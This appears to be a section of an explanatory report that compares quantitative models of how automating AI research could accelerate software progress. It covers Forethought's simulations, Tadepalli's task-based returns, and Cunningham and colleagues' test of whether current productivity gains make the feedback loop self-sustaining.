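The simulation measures AI progress in years at the recent overall pace, which includes gains from growing compute. Forethought assumes that software has supplied half of that progress, so three years of AI progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress at its recent pace.

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
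| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Forethought rounds the one-year figures to 60% and 20% and calls the whole exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

The one-year figures depend surprisingly little on r. If software progress jumped to its new pace and stayed there for a year, achieving three years of progress in that time would require a speed-up of at least 6×, and ten years would require 20×. If the speed-up lies between 2× and 32×, with every doubling in that range equally likely, the chance of achieving three years of progress is 60% and the chance of achieving ten is 17%. The full simulation, which includes returns, a ceiling and parallel labour, gives 57% and 18%. The results are similar because runs that accelerate and runs that slow down roughly cancel, so the figures depend mainly on the assumed initial speed-up.

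With the median values, the pace never rises more than about a quarter above where the jump puts it.

In the four-month column, by contrast, three years of progress requires software to improve 18 times as fast as before. The jump alone achieves that only 21% of the time, compared with 41% in the simulation. Ten years of progress would require software to improve 60 times as fast, which is outside the range, so the 12% comes entirely from runs in which progress accelerates. An r above 1 therefore matters most for the chance of an extreme outcome.

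Forethought also ran two variants. In the first, a company must use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs as progress speeds up. This dampens both accelerations and slowdowns, and the results barely change. In the second, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation, r starts at 1.7 because easy gains remain, and the ceiling is three orders of magnitude higher. The chance of at least three years of progress in one year is then 59%, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%.

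None of the runs includes pauses for a company to understand its new systems or test their safety, which would slow progress. The main runs also leave out any growth in compute after automation, which would speed it up.

### More researchers or better ones

In the Jones model, any researcher is worth some number of less able ones. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Chan and his co-authors make the same objection, and add that if quantity can't replace quality, more capable AI systems should increase research effort by more than the simple model assumes.

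Ord concludes that the usual models describe an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", rather than an intelligence explosion. In these models, the same chips run ever more copies of a researcher who never gets smarter. He regards this as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent and would presumably choose the best mix of the two. He thinks nobody has yet modelled an actual intelligence explosion.

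The model's estimate is a lower bound only if the rest of the model is right. Being able to build smarter systems as well as cheaper ones can't leave a company worse off, but a shortage of chips for experiments can reduce the returns to both below that estimate.

Forethought doubles r to account for gains in model capability. If a company gets twice as much out of its training compute, it can train a more capable model, and Forethought guesses that this helps as much as doubling the number of researchers twice. As a check, it also estimates r without any gain in capability. It starts again from 1.4 and lowers this to about 1, because a 4× gain in training efficiency reduces the compute needed to run a model of a given ability by only 2× to 4×. It then raises the estimate to between 1 and 2 to account for methods that reduce the compute needed to run finished models, such as distillation and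 lower numerical precision.

On this basis Forethought considers it fairly likely that r is above 1 even without gains in capability. But the check leaves out the last three adjustments in the main chain (for experimental compute, hardware scale and worsening returns), which together multiply r by about 0.3. Applied in full, they would lower the range from 1–2 to 0.3–0.6. Forethought's case for acceleration therefore depends on AI researchers becoming more capable as well as more numerous.

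#### When both have to improve

In the task-based model from the previous section, Tadepalli lets AI systems improve in capability, which is the share of tasks they can do, and in efficiency, which is how much they get done per unit of compute on those tasks.

Gains in efficiency alone eventually run into the tasks that only people can do. If α is the share that AI systems can do, L is the human workforce and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, research effort can never exceed

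L · (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

With his σ of 0.61, the exponent is about −2.6. Unlimited AI labour then raises research effort at most 6-fold when AI can do half of the tasks, and at most about 370-fold when it can do 90%. Gains in capability alone also fail, because the fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks, which leaves less for each.

Progress therefore keeps accelerating only if the efficiency return and the capability return are each above 1. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. The capability return is the number of times the ceiling in the formula doubles for the same increase in research.

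Tadepalli measures capability with METR's time horizon, and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than the horizon and none that are longer. He estimates how working time is spread over short and long tasks from the 96 tasks in METR's test suite. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to software.

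The estimated capability return is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22, far above the efficiency return of 1.07. The efficiency return is the lower of the two in 80% of his simulations. Both returns are above 1 in the 49% of simulations that accelerate, and in another 37% only the efficiency return is below 1. The 49% is a share of draws from ranges he chose to span the published evidence, and he warns that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

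The capability figure depends on the strong assumption that METR's tasks resemble the work inside an AI company. METR uses software and research tasks with measurable outcomes, and the hardest parts of research, such as deciding what to work on, may be hard for reasons other than how long they take. Anthropic has catalogued its research work in 378 categories, weighted by staff time, but has published only the totals. The efficiency figure leaves out compute. Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by staff growth of 0.86. If he had instead used Ho and Whitfill's growth figure of 1.15 for OpenAI's staff and compute combined, the efficiency return would be 0.80.

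Tadepalli's result is hard to reconcile with Forethought's chain, in which rapid gains in capability double r and can make up for mediocre gains in efficiency. In his model they can't, because a company with brilliant AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips still has to find a way to run more of those researchers. The results differ partly because of how he defines efficiency, which includes doing the same task better. But his main data measure how fast the cost of a fixed test score falls, so they may miss such improvements.

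The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in his results, more than any other factor. An explosion never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurs in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

### Acceleration before full automation

People still do much of the research at AI companies, so none of the scenarios above has begun. Cunningham and colleagues test whether the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain acceleration with the AI systems of 2026.

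They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale for AI models that grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Across models, doubling the training compute adds about 4.5 points, or 6.5 points for each unit of its natural logarithm. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. If x is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point, their condition for acceleration becomes

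r × x × 6.5 > 1

With r = 1, x has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the loop to sustain itself. One more point takes about 15% more software efficiency, which takes about 15% more research effort when r = 1, so the extra point has to raise research effort by at least that much. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research effort by about 15%.

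To estimate x, Cunningham and colleagues look at a longer period. When Anthropic launched its coding agent alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its staff reported getting about four times as much done with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. Since this is below 15%, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not self-sustaining over this period.

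This verdict depends on the rate of software progress, which they took to be 3× a year. The table changes only this rate and keeps the growth of research effort and the 6.5 fixed.

| Software progress per year | r | Required increase in effort per point | Required increase over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 0.83 | 18% | 19× |
| 3× | 1 | 15% | 12× |
| 6× | 1.6 | 9.4% | 4.5× |
| 10× | 2.1 | 7.3% | 3.2× |

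If the rate is 10× a year, Ho's best guess for all of training, the threshold falls to about 7%. The reported fourfold gain would exceed it, which would reverse the conclusion. The break-even rate is about 7× a year.

But the slope may not stay at 6.5. If software improves 10× a year and training compute grows 4×, a slope of 6.5 implies that the index should rise by about 24 points a year. Claude models took more than a year to gain 16 points. With software progress that fast, the slope would have to be 4.3 or less to match Claude's gains, which would raise the bar back to 11% or more. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how fast its training compute grew, so this check assumes the industry's usual rate. Still, the check suggests that faster software progress lowers the bar by less than the table shows.

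#### How much AI speeds up research

The 9% is probably too high. The fourfold gain comes from people judging their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues call it very likely an overestimate. It is also for Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. Most importantly, it describes how much faster people do their tasks, but research also needs compute. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive multiplies research effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

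The next table applies this correction to the gains that Cunningham and his co-authors list, spreading each over the same 16 points. The periods don't match exactly, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

| Reported gain | Per point, if all research effort rises this much | Per point, if only labour does |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4× (METR survey of technical workers, low end) | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| 2× (the same survey, high end) | 4.3% | 1.4% |
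| 4× (Anthropic staff) | 8.7% | 2.9% |
| 8× (code merged per engineer at Anthropic) | 13% | 4.3% |

With the correction, none of them reaches even the 7% bar. The last row doesn't really measure productivity, because engineers can merge eight times as much code without learning eight times as much.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came over the last eight points, the latest models would be adding 17% per point before the correction for compute and 5.8% after it. Cunningham and his co-authors expect the effect to be growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

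More recent figures also point upwards, but they measure something else. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI systems carry out with only high-level supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. If handing over 26% of the work took no staff time, and staff spread the time they saved over the rest, a company would get about 35% more done. The actual gain could be larger, since AI also helps with the other 74%, or smaller, since people have to check what the AI systems produce. Cunningham and his co-authors call for a randomized trial comparing successive models, which would measure x directly.

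They also derive x without a survey. If a company divides its money well, x equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by the value of one more point relative to running more copies. Older work on the trade-off between training and running models estimates that value at 0.15 to 0.3. To reach the 15% bar, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers.

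With two thirds of the budget going to experiments, even a company with no human researchers would have only a third left for this. Its x would be between 5% and 10%, which is below the 15% threshold but possibly enough to meet the 7% one. The range of 0.15 to 0.3 combines two studies of different tasks and model generations, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it out of date.
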